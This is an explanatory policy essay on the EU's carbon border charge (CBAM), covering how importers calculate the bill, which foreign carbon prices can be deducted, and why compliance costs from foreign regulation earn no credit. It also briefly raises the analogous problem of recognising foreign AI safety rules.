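# Why the EU's carbon border charge credits only foreign carbon prices, and what that implies for recognising AI safety regimes

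## How the EU charges for carbon at its border

The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is a European Union charge on the greenhouse gases that foreign producers release in making certain goods, including steel, cement and aluminium. The EU importer pays it. According to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), its purpose is to make producers outside the EU face the same carbon costs as producers inside it when they sell in the EU. An importer therefore owes less if its supplier has already paid a carbon tax at home or bought permits in a foreign emissions-trading system, but gets no deduction if the supplier spent the same amount complying with a foreign climate regulation. Economists, trade lawyers and exporting countries have objected to this difference, which also bears on the newer problem of how governments might recognise one another's rules on AI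 safety.

### Carbon prices, free allowances and leakage

Carbon pricing makes emitters pay for each tonne of greenhouse gas they release, so a firm will cut emissions wherever that costs less than paying. Governments price carbon mainly through a carbon tax, which fixes the price and lets the quantity of emissions adjust, or through emissions trading, which sets the total quantity and leaves the price to the market.

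The EU charges power stations and heavy industry for carbon through the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which began in 2005. A plant must surrender one allowance for each tonne of CO2 it emits, and plants buy allowances at auction or from one another. The EU caps the number of allowances and lowers the cap every year, at a rate of 4.3% for 2024 to 2027 and 4.4% from 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026).

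Governments have given heavy industry most of its allowances for free. A plant's free allocation depends on its output and on a benchmark for emissions per tonne of product, based on the cleanest plants in the sector. A steelworks that emits less than its free allocation can sell the spare allowances, and one that emits more must buy the difference, so both gain financially from each tonne of emissions they cut.

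The EU gives free allowances to limit carbon leakage, the shift of production and emissions to countries with weaker climate policy. If a European cement maker pays for carbon and a competitor across the border does not, customers may switch to the competitor. Europe then loses the plant, but global emissions do not fall, and they rise if the foreign kiln is dirtier. It is hard to tell from past trade how large this effect would be at a full carbon price, because free allowances have sheltered the most exposed industries.

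Free allocation means that governments forgo auction revenue and that the price of steel or cement reflects less of the cost of its emissions, so buyers have less reason to use it sparingly. A border charge addresses leakage by putting the carbon cost on imports as well. Under Article 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023), which created CBAM, the charge is to replace free allocation as the protection against leakage. On the schedule EU lawmakers adopted in 2023, free allocation in the CBAM sectors falls by 2.5% in 2026, by nearly half by 2030 and to zero in 2034.

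### Three ways to make a producer cut emissions

Other governments go after the same tonnes by different means, and CBAM does not treat those means alike.

An explicit carbon price is a payment per tonne of greenhouse gas, made through a carbon tax or emissions trading. For example, large industrial plants in Singapore pay a carbon tax on each tonne they emit.

An indirect carbon price makes fossil energy more expensive, but lawmakers do not set it per tonne of greenhouse gas. Fuel excise taxes are the usual example. Burning a litre of diesel releases about 2.7 kilograms of CO2, so a tax of 20 cents a litre costs the buyer roughly 75 euros per tonne of CO2, about the price of an EU allowance in early 2026. The tax is still an indirect carbon price because the government charges it per litre, and it may have introduced the tax to pay for roads.

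A non-price policy cuts emissions without charging for them. In 2012 Canada adopted a performance standard of 420 tonnes of CO2 per gigawatt-hour for coal-fired power stations, less than half of what an ordinary coal plant emits. An owner could comply by capturing carbon or by closing the plant. Both can be very expensive, but the owner pays no charge for any CO2 the plant still emits.

### What an importer declares

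Only an authorised importer may bring CBAM goods into the EU. The importer files a declaration by 30 September each year for the previous calendar year. The first declaration, for 2026, is due in September 2027.

The declaration starts with the quantity of each good, in tonnes, or in megawatt-hours for electricity. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) lists the sectors now covered as steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. An amendment of October 2025 exempts anyone who imports no more than 50 tonnes of these goods in a year, but the exemption does not apply to electricity or hydrogen. The Commission, the EU's executive, reviews the threshold annually so that the exemption covers no more than 1% of the emissions. The regulation also exempts goods from countries that take part in the EU ETS, as Norway does, or have linked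 their own trading system to it, as Switzerland has, provided that producers there actually pay the carbon price, with no rebates beyond those the EU itself gives.

The charge also depends on the good's embedded emissions, the greenhouse gases released in making it. These include direct emissions from the production process, including its heating and cooling, and indirect emissions from generating the electricity it uses. For several goods, including steel and aluminium, only direct emissions count. The importer can use either the foreign plant's actual emissions, which an accredited verifier must check, or a default value set by the Commission. According to the Luxembourg government's *CBAM certificates and price*, the Commission based the default for each product and country on that country's most common production route, then added a mark-up to encourage the use of real data. An importer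 has good reason to pay for a verifier if the plant is cleaner than its national default, but may prefer the default if the plant is much dirtier.

The importer then subtracts an adjustment for free allocation. EU steelmakers still receive free allowances for most of their emissions, so without the adjustment an importer would pay for tonnes that a European competitor emits at no charge. The adjustment is the benchmark for the good multiplied by the CBAM factor, which is the share of free allocation still in place. The factor is 97.5% in 2026 and falls as free allocation shrinks. The charge therefore starts small, and in the first year an importer pays, in effect, for emissions above the benchmark and a small share of those below it.

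The importer may then claim a deduction for a carbon price paid in another country, if the price was explicit and the producer effectively paid it, net of rebates and other compensation. Haas (2026) reports in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* that the Commission has set out the detailed rules in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2498, which lists Turkey's emissions-trading system among the qualifying schemes.

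The importer surrenders one CBAM certificate for each remaining tonne of emissions. Importers buy certificates from the authorities on a central platform, at a price the Commission sets as the weighted average of EU ETS auction prices. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* gives 75.36 euros for goods imported in the first quarter of 2026. Crane (2026), in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*, a report for Turkish exporters, puts the latest price, for the third quarter, at 82.32 euros. The Commission is due to publish the fourth-quarter price on 4 January 2027 and will then publish a new price every week.

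The price follows the auctions, so it also responds to EU politics. According to EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, allowances peaked above 92 euros in January 2026 and then fell when the Commission signalled that it would revise the EU ETS. European customers of a foreign steel mill therefore owed a smaller carbon charge, for reasons unrelated to the mill or its government.

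### The bill as a formula

Put together, the steps come to this:

bill = (E − F) × P − C

E is the embedded emissions in tonnes, F is the adjustment for free allocation, P is the price of a certificate, and C is the carbon price effectively paid abroad, as a sum of money. EUROMETAL prints much the same formula for a tonne of steel. The law applies the deduction to the number of certificates instead of the bill, so the importer surrenders E − F − C/P certificates and pays P for each. The two methods give the same charge as long as officials convert the foreign payment into certificates at the same price the importer pays.

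Suppose that making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of CO2, that the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes, and that the mill has paid 10 euros in carbon tax at home. In 2026 the adjustment is 1.4 × 0.975, or 1.365 tonnes, so the importer is charged for the remaining 0.635 tonnes. At 75.36 euros per tonne of CO2, the charge is 47.85 euros, or 37.85 after deducting the tax paid at home. Once free allocation has ended, the charge on the same steel would be 140.72 euros, assuming the same carbon price and deduction. Because most of the charge has yet to take effect, most of the value of getting a foreign policy recognised will also come later.

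EU institutions control two of the four terms, the rules for free allocation and the certificate price. A foreign government's policies can change the bill through the other two, the emissions and the deduction. Say the mill's government orders it to become more efficient, and its emissions fall from 2 tonnes to 1.8 with no change in the basic process. If the importer declares verified emissions, the bill drops by 0.2 × 75.36, or 15.07 euros. If the mill instead paid another 15.07 euros in carbon tax, the bill would fall by the same amount, through C. But if the mill spent 40 euros per tonne of steel on new equipment to comply with the order, the importer would get credit for the lower emissions but not for the 40 euros. Most of the dispute over CBAM and foreign regulation is about whether that is fair.

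### A charge still being phased in

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the regulation in May 2023. From October 2023 importers had to report embedded emissions but paid nothing. The charging phase began on 1 January 2026, as S&P Global notes, and imports since that day create a debt. Importers can buy certificates from 1 February 2027, according to *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026). From 2027 they must also hold, at the end of each quarter, certificates for at least half of the emissions embedded in their imports since the start of that year. As of December 2026, no importer has bought a certificate, so any effect on trade so far comes from firms planning for a future bill that they can already calculate.

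The charge may already have raised steel prices. Neder (2026), in *EU ETS amendments*, a position paper from the campaign group Sandbag, cites market analysts who saw European prices rise in January 2026 by 13 euros a tonne for flat steel and 9 euros for long steel. Sandbag says this was well above the increase in EU steelmakers' own net carbon costs. Imports carry relatively more carbon cost than European steel, so the charge pushes some of them out of the market and lets European mills raise their prices. One month of prices is weak evidence because many other things affect the steel market, but the mechanism is plausible and is roughly how a border charge should work.

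The figures matter because the EU is reconsidering how fast to withdraw the free allowances. On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed delaying the end of free allocation in the CBAM sectors until 2038, to ease the pressure on industry. In September Peter Liese, the member of the European Parliament steering the reform there, also proposed more free allocation, arguing that companies need the money to decarbonise. Neder replies that CBAM already gives them protection and pricing power, which makes at least part of the subsidy redundant, and that the free allowances withdrawn from iron and steel plants in 2026 are worth only about 230 million euros. A slower phase-out would also help foreign producers in one respect, because F would stay larger for longer and importers would go on paying for fewer tonnes.

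On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal to extend the charge to 417 downstream goods, which are products made from the basic materials, from 1 January 2028 (The News International, *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee*, 2026). Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally. As long as the charge falls on steel but not on things made of steel, a company can avoid it by moving manufacturing abroad and importing the finished product, which is leakage further along the supply chain.

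A country that restricts market access for AI systems built under weak safety rules must also decide which foreign rules are good enough. It would have to decide without a standard unit like a tonne of emissions or a market price like that of an emissions allowance.

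## What counts as a carbon price paid abroad

A foreign producer's carbon payments enter the bill as C, so the size of the deduction depends on what EU law accepts as a carbon price. The 2023 CBAM regulation contains the definition and the main conditions, but leaves the detailed rules to the Commission. The Commission opened a four-week consultation on a draft of these rules on 13 May 2026, as Bledsoe, Brisson and colleagues (2026) describe in *European Commission publishes draft implementing rules on CBAM carbon price deductions*. It published the final text, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2498, on 16 November, according to Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026). By then importers had been incurring charges for more than ten months without knowing exactly what they could deduct.

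Most of the world's emissions carry no carbon price to subtract. The European Commission counts some 80 carbon pricing instruments in 95 jurisdictions, and these instruments covered about 28% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. A plant outside those schemes has a C of zero, even if its government regulates it strictly by other means.

### A payment calculated on greenhouse gases

Article 3(29) of the regulation, as consolidated on EUR-Lex, defines a carbon price as money paid in a third country under a scheme to reduce carbon emissions. The payment must take the form of a tax, levy or fee, or of allowances in an emissions-trading system, and must be calculated on the greenhouse gases released during the production of the goods.

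Singapore's carbon tax meets every part of this definition, but a diesel excise charged by the litre does not. The money a steelmaker spends on a new furnace to comply with an efficiency rule doesn't meet it either, because it goes to the furnace maker and isn't calculated from tonnes of greenhouse gas emitted.

The distinction between a carbon price and a fuel tax is narrow. Japan collects its climate tax on oil, gas and coal by volume or weight, much like an ordinary excise. But lawmakers set the rate at 289 yen per tonne of CO2 and calculated the charge on each fuel from its carbon content, which appears to make the tax a carbon price under the wording of Article 3(29). A government could probably turn an old fuel tax into a carbon price by rewriting the rates in terms of carbon and adopting the result as climate policy, with little change in what anyone pays.

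Like the EU, the UK government will give relief only for explicit carbon prices under its own border charge, which it plans to apply from January 2027.

### Binding on the whole sector, including domestic sales

The Commission accepts only schemes that producers cannot opt out of. Haas reports that the final regulation covers taxes, levies, fees, and payments under mandatory emissions trading or baseline-and-credit systems. In a baseline-and-credit system, producers pay only for emissions above a set intensity. Fastmarkets' *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM* reports that the May draft explicitly required a scheme to impose obligations on all operators in the sector without discrimination. A steelmaker therefore gets no deduction for buying carbon offsets to please its customers or for charging its own divisions a carbon price.

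Japan's trading scheme illustrates this condition. *企业绿色转型进行时* (刘, 2026), a review of carbon markets for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Japan made its voluntary scheme mandatory in April 2026. A Japanese mill's payments under the voluntary version would fail the test, while the same sum paid since April could pass it.

The scheme must also apply to goods sold at home, not just to exports. This matters because a home tax on exports to the EU can change who pays without changing the total. Suppose free allocation has ended, a tonne of steel carries 2 tonnes of CO2, and certificates cost 75 euros per tonne of CO2, so the EU charge is 150 euros before any credit. If the mill's government taxes that steel at 10 euros per tonne of CO2, the mill pays 20 euros at home and the importer pays 130 in Europe. If the tax is 30 euros, the mill pays 60 and the importer pays 90. Either way,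 they pay 150 euros in total, and together they save 75 euros for each tonne of CO2 the mill avoids.

A government that taxed only the steel bound for Europe would collect money that the EU would otherwise have collected, so its industry would pay nothing extra and its mills would have no new reason to cut emissions. A foreign carbon price changes behaviour through the steel sold elsewhere, mainly at home, and the condition on domestic sales requires the government to charge for that steel too. That condition has little effect in a country whose plants export nearly all their output to the EU.

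### Free allowances and refunds

The condition that the producer must have effectively paid the price comes from Article 9 of the CBAM regulation. Haas lists what producers must take off under the implementing regulation: free allowances, exemptions, reduced tax rates, refunds and other forms of compensation. For a trading system, the calculation comes to this:

C = p × (E − A) − R

Here p is the foreign allowance price, E is the plant's emissions under the scheme, A is the number of allowances it received for free, and R is any refund from the government. Suppose a mill emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, receives free allowances for 1.8 tonnes and buys allowances for the other 0.2 tonnes at 10 euros per tonne of CO2. The deduction is the 2 euros it paid per tonne of steel. If the government later refunds 50 cents of that, the deduction falls to 1.50 euros.

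This condition matters most for China, which has given industry most of its allowances for free. Caixin reports that only the money Chinese companies spend on buying allowances can count towards the deduction.

The EU credits the 1 euro per tonne that the mill in the example pays on average, although the mill's incentive to cut emissions is 10 euros per tonne. An economist could object that a free allowance still has a cost. The mill can sell any allowance it does not use, so each extra tonne it emits costs it 10 euros, even if a free allowance covers that tonne. But crediting only the payment fits CBAM's purpose of equalising carbon costs, and it matches how the EU uses F to account for its own free allowances. As F shrinks, this will become costly for exporters with generous free allocation at home, because they will have almost nothing to deduct from a much larger charge.

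Compensation is harder to identify than free allocation. A payment to each company in proportion to the carbon tax it paid is clearly a refund. A grant towards a new furnace, funded from the revenue of the same tax, could be compensation or ordinary industrial policy. EU governments compensate some factories for the carbon costs in their electricity bills, so they know that such help can take many forms. A foreign government that wants to keep its industry's goodwill without losing the deduction has a reason to choose less visible forms of compensation.

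Some foreign schemes cover gases that CBAM leaves out, or define a plant's boundaries differently. Fastmarkets reports that the May draft allowed a mismatch of up to 5% between the emissions a foreign scheme covers and those CBAM covers.

### Carbon credits

Some governments let companies meet part of their obligation with carbon credits, which represent emissions that a project elsewhere has avoided or removed. Singapore, for example, allows companies to cover up to 5% of their taxable emissions with approved international credits. A company that uses credits may spend less than the tax would have cost, and it is paying to reduce emissions other than its own.

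In its May draft, the Commission capped international credits at 10% of emissions and treated any emissions covered by credits beyond the cap as carrying no carbon price. A mill that emitted 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and covered 0.4 tonnes with credits could therefore count credits for only 0.2 tonnes. Singapore's limit on international credits is well below the cap.

Such a cap is a compromise. Plants in the EU ETS have not been able to use international credits since 2021, so a European steelmaker could complain that its foreign competitor is meeting a carbon obligation with credits that it cannot use itself. But excluding credits altogether would ignore money that a foreign producer had paid under a binding scheme, and Article 9 requires the Commission to take such payments into account.

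### Default prices and proof of payment

An importer that declares a plant's actual emissions can base the deduction on the plant's own payments, if an independent certifier has checked them, or on a default carbon price that the Commission publishes. Haas reports that an importer that declares default emissions must use the default carbon price. This keeps the calculation consistent, because a plant's payment depends on its actual emissions, not on those of the country's typical plant.

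Many steel products start from materials that another company made, such as pig iron, and the carbon price paid on those materials counts too. Where certified data were unavailable, the Commission's draft let importers use default carbon prices for these materials and for the emissions from generating a plant's electricity. Without that option, an exporter might need payment records from suppliers that don't want to share them.

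To claim an actual payment, the operator of the foreign plant fills in the Commission's electronic template and attaches its emissions verification, payment records, allowance transactions and details of any rebates. A certifier must conclude with reasonable assurance, the stricter of the two usual auditing standards, that the plant paid the costs and calculated them correctly. Under Article 9, the certifier must be independent of both the importer and the producing country's authorities, so a letter from the foreign environment ministry is not enough.

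In the last step, officials convert the foreign payment into euros at an annual exchange rate that the Commission publishes, then divide by the annual average certificate price to get the number of certificates to deduct. For 2026 this creates a small distortion, because the importer pays a different certificate price for each quarter's goods. If the annual average is 79 euros, a payment of 10 euros reduces the number of certificates owed by 0.127. That saves the importer 9.54 euros on steel that arrived in the first quarter, when the certificate price was 75.36 euros, and 10.42 euros on steel that arrived in the third, when it was 82.32 euros. The differences are too small to change anyone's plans, though a year of volatile allowance prices would widen them.

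### The systems on the list

Taşkın (2026), in *Türkiye'nin emisyon ticaret sistemi AB'nin karbon tüzüğünde yer aldı*, reports that the Commission listed the recognised schemes in an annex to the regulation. Besides Turkey's, Haas names the schemes of China, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and several other countries. This was a clear change for China, because as late as September 刘 complained that the EU did not recognise Chinese carbon pricing, which left exporters to pay twice.

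Being on the list does not guarantee a deduction. In August, Ata (2026) found in *Türkiye ETS Yönetmeliği yürürlükte* that Turkey's trading regulation was in force but companies were still waiting for decisions on the pilot timetable, free allocation and the cost of carbon. Until a Turkish mill has to buy an allowance, its European customers have nothing to deduct. British producers are better placed because UK allowances have in recent years sold for several times the price of Chinese or Korean ones.

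The Commission therefore had to decide only whether the Chinese and Turkish systems each belong to the right category of scheme, not whether they are as good as the EU's. The credit is then calculated from payment records. That made it relatively easy to admit countries whose climate policies differ widely.

### When a performance standard becomes a carbon price

The categories are less distinct than the law suggests, and baseline-and-credit systems are the clearest example. In these systems, the government sets a baseline, usually in emissions per tonne of product, rather than capping total emissions as the EU ETS does. Plants that emit less than the baseline earn credits, which plants that emit more must buy. Total emissions can therefore rise if output does. Liu notes that many of the newer trading systems, mostly in Asia and Latin America, are moving towards designs based on emissions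 intensity.

Under India's Carbon Credit Trading Scheme, the government gives each plant in the covered industries a target for emissions per tonne of product. Plants that beat their targets receive certificates they can sell, and plants that miss them must buy certificates to make up the difference.

Under an ordinary performance standard, a regulator could tell every steel plant to emit no more than 1.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. If one plant emits 2.0 tonnes and another 1.8, the first is breaking the law and the second gets nothing for doing better. If the regulator lets the first plant pay the second for its spare 0.1 tonnes, both comply, and the standard and average emissions stay the same. Economists call this a tradable performance standard, and it is hard to distinguish from a baseline-and-credit system. Allowing the plants to trade creates a payment per tonne of CO2, which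 could then be deducted from the EU's border charge.

The following hypothetical example assumes that free allocation in the EU has ended, that each plant emits 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and that a certificate costs 75 euros. All other amounts are in euros per tonne of steel.

| Policy in the producing country | Producer's cost at home | Deduction | EU bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No climate policy | 0 | 0 | 150 |
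| Baseline of 1.9 t, credits at 10 euros | 1 | 1 | 149 |
| Emissions trading at 10 euros, 1.8 t free | 2 | 2 | 148 |
| Carbon tax of 10 euros on all emissions | 20 | 20 | 130 |
| Limit of 2.0 t without trading, met with new equipment | 20 | 0 | 150 |

The plant under the carbon tax and the plant under the limit have each spent 20 euros, but importers can deduct only the tax. The equipment still reduces the bill by lowering the emissions that the importer declares. The plant under the baseline-and-credit system has spent far less than either, and its importer can deduct the full amount.

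The small deduction for the baseline-and-credit system is also a poor measure of how strongly the system encourages producers to cut emissions. A plant that emits a tenth of a tonne less saves 1 euro under either that system or the carbon tax, so the incentive is the same. The deduction is twenty times larger under the tax because the plant pays for all 2.0 tonnes instead of only the last 0.1. A cleaner plant at 1.8 tonnes would earn money from the baseline-and-credit system and have no payment to deduct.

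The default carbon price is unlikely to help these producers. Plants buy credits from one another, so payments and receipts roughly cancel across the industry. If the Commission based its default on the industry's average net cost, the default would be close to zero, and a plant that had bought credits would need certified records to claim anything.

The Commission admits such systems even though Article 3(29) mentions allowances and they use credits. One good reason is that free allocation gives the EU's own system much the same structure for heavy industry, with the benchmark as the baseline. At a carbon price p, a plant with emissions E and a foreign baseline B pays p × (E − B). The emissions trading formula is the same, with free allowances in place of B. The EU also caps total emissions, but the cap does not appear in an individual plant's accounts. The Commission could hardly reject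 India's design for charging only above a baseline while EU mills still receive most of their allowances for free.

Once the Commission admits them, the line between price and regulation depends on fairly small details of legal design. Canada has policies on both sides of that line. Its performance standard for coal-fired power stations involves no payment per tonne, while its output-based pricing system charges large industrial plants for emissions above a standard for their product. If a government instead fined plants 10 euros for each tonne of CO2 above 1.9, the plant in the example would pay 1 euro, the same as it pays for credits. It is doubtful that a fine for breaking a rule is a "tax, levy or fee", but a government that wanted the deduction could rename the fine.

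### Cost without a test of quality

Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group in Brussels, objects that the Commission looks at what a producer has paid and ignores the quality of the scheme. Payments under a foreign scheme count in full even if the government sets its cap too high, checks emissions badly or rarely punishes cheating.

Limiting the deduction to what the supplier paid partly solves the problem of lax schemes. A scheme with too many allowances has a low price and so produces a small deduction, and allowances that a government gives away produce none. If companies pay 1 euro per tonne of steel under a foreign scheme, an importer who would otherwise owe 150 euros still owes 149, so nobody needs to rate the scheme's ambition.

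Weak checking of emissions abroad is also less of a problem than it seems. An importer that claims an actual payment must also declare actual emissions, and an accredited verifier must check them under the EU's rules. A foreign plant that underreports to its own government pays less at home, so it has less to deduct.

The objection is stronger when a company really pays but the environment does not benefit. For example, a company can pay a substantial price for carbon credits from a forest that nobody was going to cut down, and a certifier who checks the invoices will find nothing wrong. Compensation can also be hidden, so that a scheme with a high official price and a discreet subsidy that offsets it would earn a large deduction. The Commission's cap on credits limits the first problem, and the rules on refunds are meant to catch the second, but both depend on what a certifier can see from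 the plant's records.

The Commission also had limited legal room to add criteria for quality. Under Article 9, it settles how to convert payments into certificates, what evidence importers need, what counts as a rebate and who may certify. Grading foreign schemes is not among those tasks, and under EU law an implementing regulation may fill in the details of its parent law but not add to its essential terms. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the Commission did require that schemes bind producers and cover domestic sales, and neither condition appears explicitly in Article 3(29) or Article 9. It could perhaps have added a minimum standard of enforcement as well. But it would then have had to judge how well foreign governments run their climate policies, and defend each judgement to the government concerned. By contrast, an auditor can establish whether a mill in Gujarat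 paid for its credits without assessing Indian climate policy.

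## How foreign regulation lowers the bill through measured emissions

A foreign efficiency rule can lower the bill by reducing E, the emissions that the importer declares, even though it adds nothing to C, the deduction for carbon prices paid abroad. *Accounting for Carbon Pricing in Third Countries* (Boute 2024) defends the EU's design on this ground, arguing that critics who think CBAM ignores regulation have looked only at the deduction. When an importer declares a plant's actual emissions, anything that made the plant cleaner lowers the bill, including an emission standard, an efficiency requirement or a ban on an old technology.

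Nicholas Stern and Hans Peter Lankes made this point earlier in LSE's *Collaborating and delivering on climate action through a Climate Club* (2022), a report to the G7. They called the EU's approach outcome-based. It charges for the carbon in the product, so a policy that reduces that carbon also reduces the charge. Galiffa and Garcia Bercero (2022), two Commission trade officials writing in a personal capacity, used the same reasoning in *How WTO-Consistent Tools can Ensure the Decarbonization of Emission-Intensive Industrial Sectors* to answer people who asked why American exporters get no reduction in the charge for obeying American climate rules. They thought the question rested on a misunderstanding of how CBAM works.

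Boute adds that a standard affects a plant's emissions more directly than a carbon price does. A plant can pay a carbon tax and go on emitting, but if it breaks a standard, it has to change its process or stop. Measured emissions should therefore reflect a standard at least as well as they reflect a tax, though they don't show what the plant spent to comply.

### A steel plant under a performance standard

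A hypothetical steel plant outside the EU emits 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. In this example, free allocation has ended, a certificate costs 75 euros, and importers pass the whole charge back to the plant by paying less for its steel. The plant's government then sets a limit of 1.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel.

If avoiding a tonne of CO2 costs 50 euros, the plant spends 30 euros per tonne of steel on the cut and bears a border charge of 105 euros on the remaining 1.4 tonnes of CO2, for a total of 135 euros. An EU producer with the same technology would make the same cut without any standard, because avoiding a tonne for 50 euros is cheaper than buying an allowance for 75, so its total would also be 135 euros. An exporter whose government taxes CO2 at 75 euros a tonne would have the same total, because the importer could deduct the tax in full from the border charge.

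If avoiding each tonne of emissions costs 120 euros, the regulated plant must still cut its emissions. It spends 72 euros doing so and bears the same 105-euro charge at the border, for a total of 177 euros. The EU producer would leave its emissions at 2.0 tonnes and pay 150 euros for allowances, 27 euros less than the regulated plant. The table gives both cases, in euros per tonne of steel except where marked.

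| Producer | Cost per tonne of CO2 avoided | Emissions (t) | Spent on the cut | Paid for emissions | Total | Who collects the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter under the standard | 50 | 1.4 | 30 | 105 | 135 | The EU |
| EU producer | 50 | 1.4 | 30 | 105 | 135 | The EU |
| Exporter under a 75-euro tax | 50 | 1.4 | 30 | 105 | 135 | The home treasury |
| Exporter under the standard | 120 | 1.4 | 72 | 105 | 177 | The EU |
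| EU producer | 120 | 2.0 | 0 | 150 | 150 | The EU |
| Exporter under a 75-euro tax | 120 | 2.0 | 0 | 150 | 150 | The home treasury |

In the 50-euro case, the exporter is equally well off under the standard and the tax, but a government that chooses the standard leaves 105 euros per tonne of exported steel for the EU to collect. Marín Durán (2023), in *Securing Compatibility of Carbon Border Adjustments*, notes that the Commission expected CBAM to bring in more than 2.1 billion euros by 2030 and planned to put most of it into the EU budget. She argues that the EU should return what it collects on developing countries' goods, to help pay for cutting emissions there.

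Whether the steel company prefers the standard or the tax depends on where it sells the rest of its output. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) reports that China's exports of flat steel covered by the charge amount to 0.8% of its flat steel production. Suppose the plant in the 50-euro case sells one tonne in every hundred to the EU. Under the standard, a hundred tonnes of steel cost it 3,000 euros in abatement and 105 euros at the border. Under the tax, they cost it 13,500 euros, because it pays tax on the remaining emissions from all hundred tonnes. Its government could keep the 105 euros from going to the EU by introducing the tax, but the company would oppose the change.

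Free allocation doesn't change the value of a cut as long as the plant's emissions stay above the EU's adjustment, F. With a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes, F is 1.365 in 2026, so the cut from 2.0 to 1.4 tonnes reduces the bill from 47.63 euros to 2.63. The saving is 45 euros, as it would be without free allocation. But the bill cannot fall below zero, so a foreign plant gains nothing from CBAM by going below 1.365 tonnes, whereas an EU plant would have spare allowances to sell.

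### Whether regulated producers pay twice

According to Boute, *From Unilateral Border Carbon Adjustments to Cooperation in Climate Clubs* (Espa and Holzer, 2023) objects that a regulated foreign producer may pay for carbon twice, once in the EU and once, implicitly, at home. Marín Durán similarly argues that CBAM does not account for the implicit carbon price of efficiency and emission standards, and charges the producers who obey them the full EU price.

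In the steel example, however, the plant never pays twice for the same tonne of CO2. It pays for equipment to avoid 0.6 tonnes, which the border charge does not cover. It pays the charge on the other 1.4 tonnes, which the standard lets it emit for free. A plant that paid the 75-euro tax at home and got no deduction would pay twice, because it would owe each government 105 euros for the same 1.4 tonnes.

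The objection does hold in a narrower sense when the standard requires cuts that cost more than a certificate. Each tonne avoided saves the exporter 75 euros at the border, whatever it cost to avoid. For a standard that removes *a* tonnes at a cost of *k* euros each, the exporter's net cost is:

a × (k − P)

P is the certificate price. At 50 euros per tonne avoided, the result is −15, so on steel sold to the EU the cut saves more in certificates than it costs. At 120 euros the result is 27, which is also the amount by which the exporter's cost exceeds the EU producer's. The EU producer avoids this extra cost because it can choose to emit and pay, which the regulated exporter is not allowed to do.

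A standard can put an exporter at a disadvantage even if the average cost of meeting it is well below the EU carbon price. Suppose the plant reaches 1.4 tonnes in six steps of 0.1 tonnes, which cost 10, 20, 30, 40, 80 and 120 euros per tonne of CO2. The average is still 50, and the regulated plant's total cost is still 135 euros. The EU producer would stop after four steps, at 1.6 tonnes, for a total cost of only 130 euros.

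Such standards are probably common. Boute accepts that regulation often costs more per tonne than emissions-trading allowances, and that measured emissions do not reflect the full cost of complying. Boute still defends the EU's choice because there is no established way to convert the cost of a standard into a carbon price. Whether the uncredited cost amounts to discrimination under World Trade Organization rules is a separate legal question.

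It is also not obvious that the EU should cover the 27 euros. They result from a foreign government's decision to require expensive cuts, and CBAM reduces the disadvantage this decision creates against other foreign plants. Without a border charge, the regulated plant would bear 72 euros more than an unregulated foreign rival with the same technology. With the charge, the rival bears 150 euros on steel sold to the EU, and the gap narrows to 27 euros.

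Marín Durán has another objection, which the arithmetic does not resolve. Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, countries choose their own means of cutting emissions, and rich countries are supposed to take the lead. Marín Durán thinks that expecting developing countries to reduce emissions is compatible with the treaty, but expecting them to bear the same carbon costs as the EU is not. A plant in a poor country that emits 1.4 tonnes, the same as its European competitor, still bears a charge of 105 euros. The plant is not charged twice, but one can reasonably doubt that it should pay the European price.

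The double-payment objection fits fuel taxes better than it fits standards. If the plant also paid a fuel excise worth 20 euros per tonne of CO2, it would owe 28 euros on the same 1.4 tonnes for which its steel is charged 105 euros at the border. Using less fuel would reduce E, but the tax on the remaining fuel would not be deducted from the border charge. Boute agrees with the critics here and proposes crediting indirect carbon prices to the extent that they exceed those in the EU, where producers may pay energy taxes too.

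### Default values

Foreign regulation lowers the charge in this way only if the importer declares the plant's actual emissions. An importer that uses a default value pays the same charge however clean the plant has become.

The Commission set the current defaults in December 2025. It explained its method in the law's recitals, reproduced in the Norwegian database Europalov as *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025). The Commission adds the mark-up because a particular plant may be dirtier than its country's average. It could not reliably measure how much plants vary abroad, so it based the mark-up on the variation among EU plants. The mark-up rises over the first few years and is lower for fertilisers. If the data for a good are too unreliable, the Commission should instead average the figures for the ten most carbon-intensive exporting countries that have reliable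 data.

Suppose the default for the steel plant's country is 2.0 tonnes and the mark-up is 10%. The importer pays for 2.2 tonnes, or 165 euros. In the 50-euro case, the regulated plant bears 195 euros, while an unregulated plant next door bears 165. Boute's argument fails completely here because the 0.6 tonnes that the standard removed do not reduce the charge.

A nationwide standard could eventually lower the default. If every plant came down to 1.4 tonnes and the Commission recalculated the default on that basis, the importer would pay for 1.54 tonnes, or 115.50 euros. But the law doesn't require a revision until December 2027, although the Commission is urged to try for 2026. A single plant also has little influence over a national figure, which is why Mehling and Ritz (2023), in *Determining emissions in traded goods under a border carbon adjustment*, criticise default values for distorting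 a producer's incentive to cut emissions. Providing that incentive is the main purpose of a carbon price.

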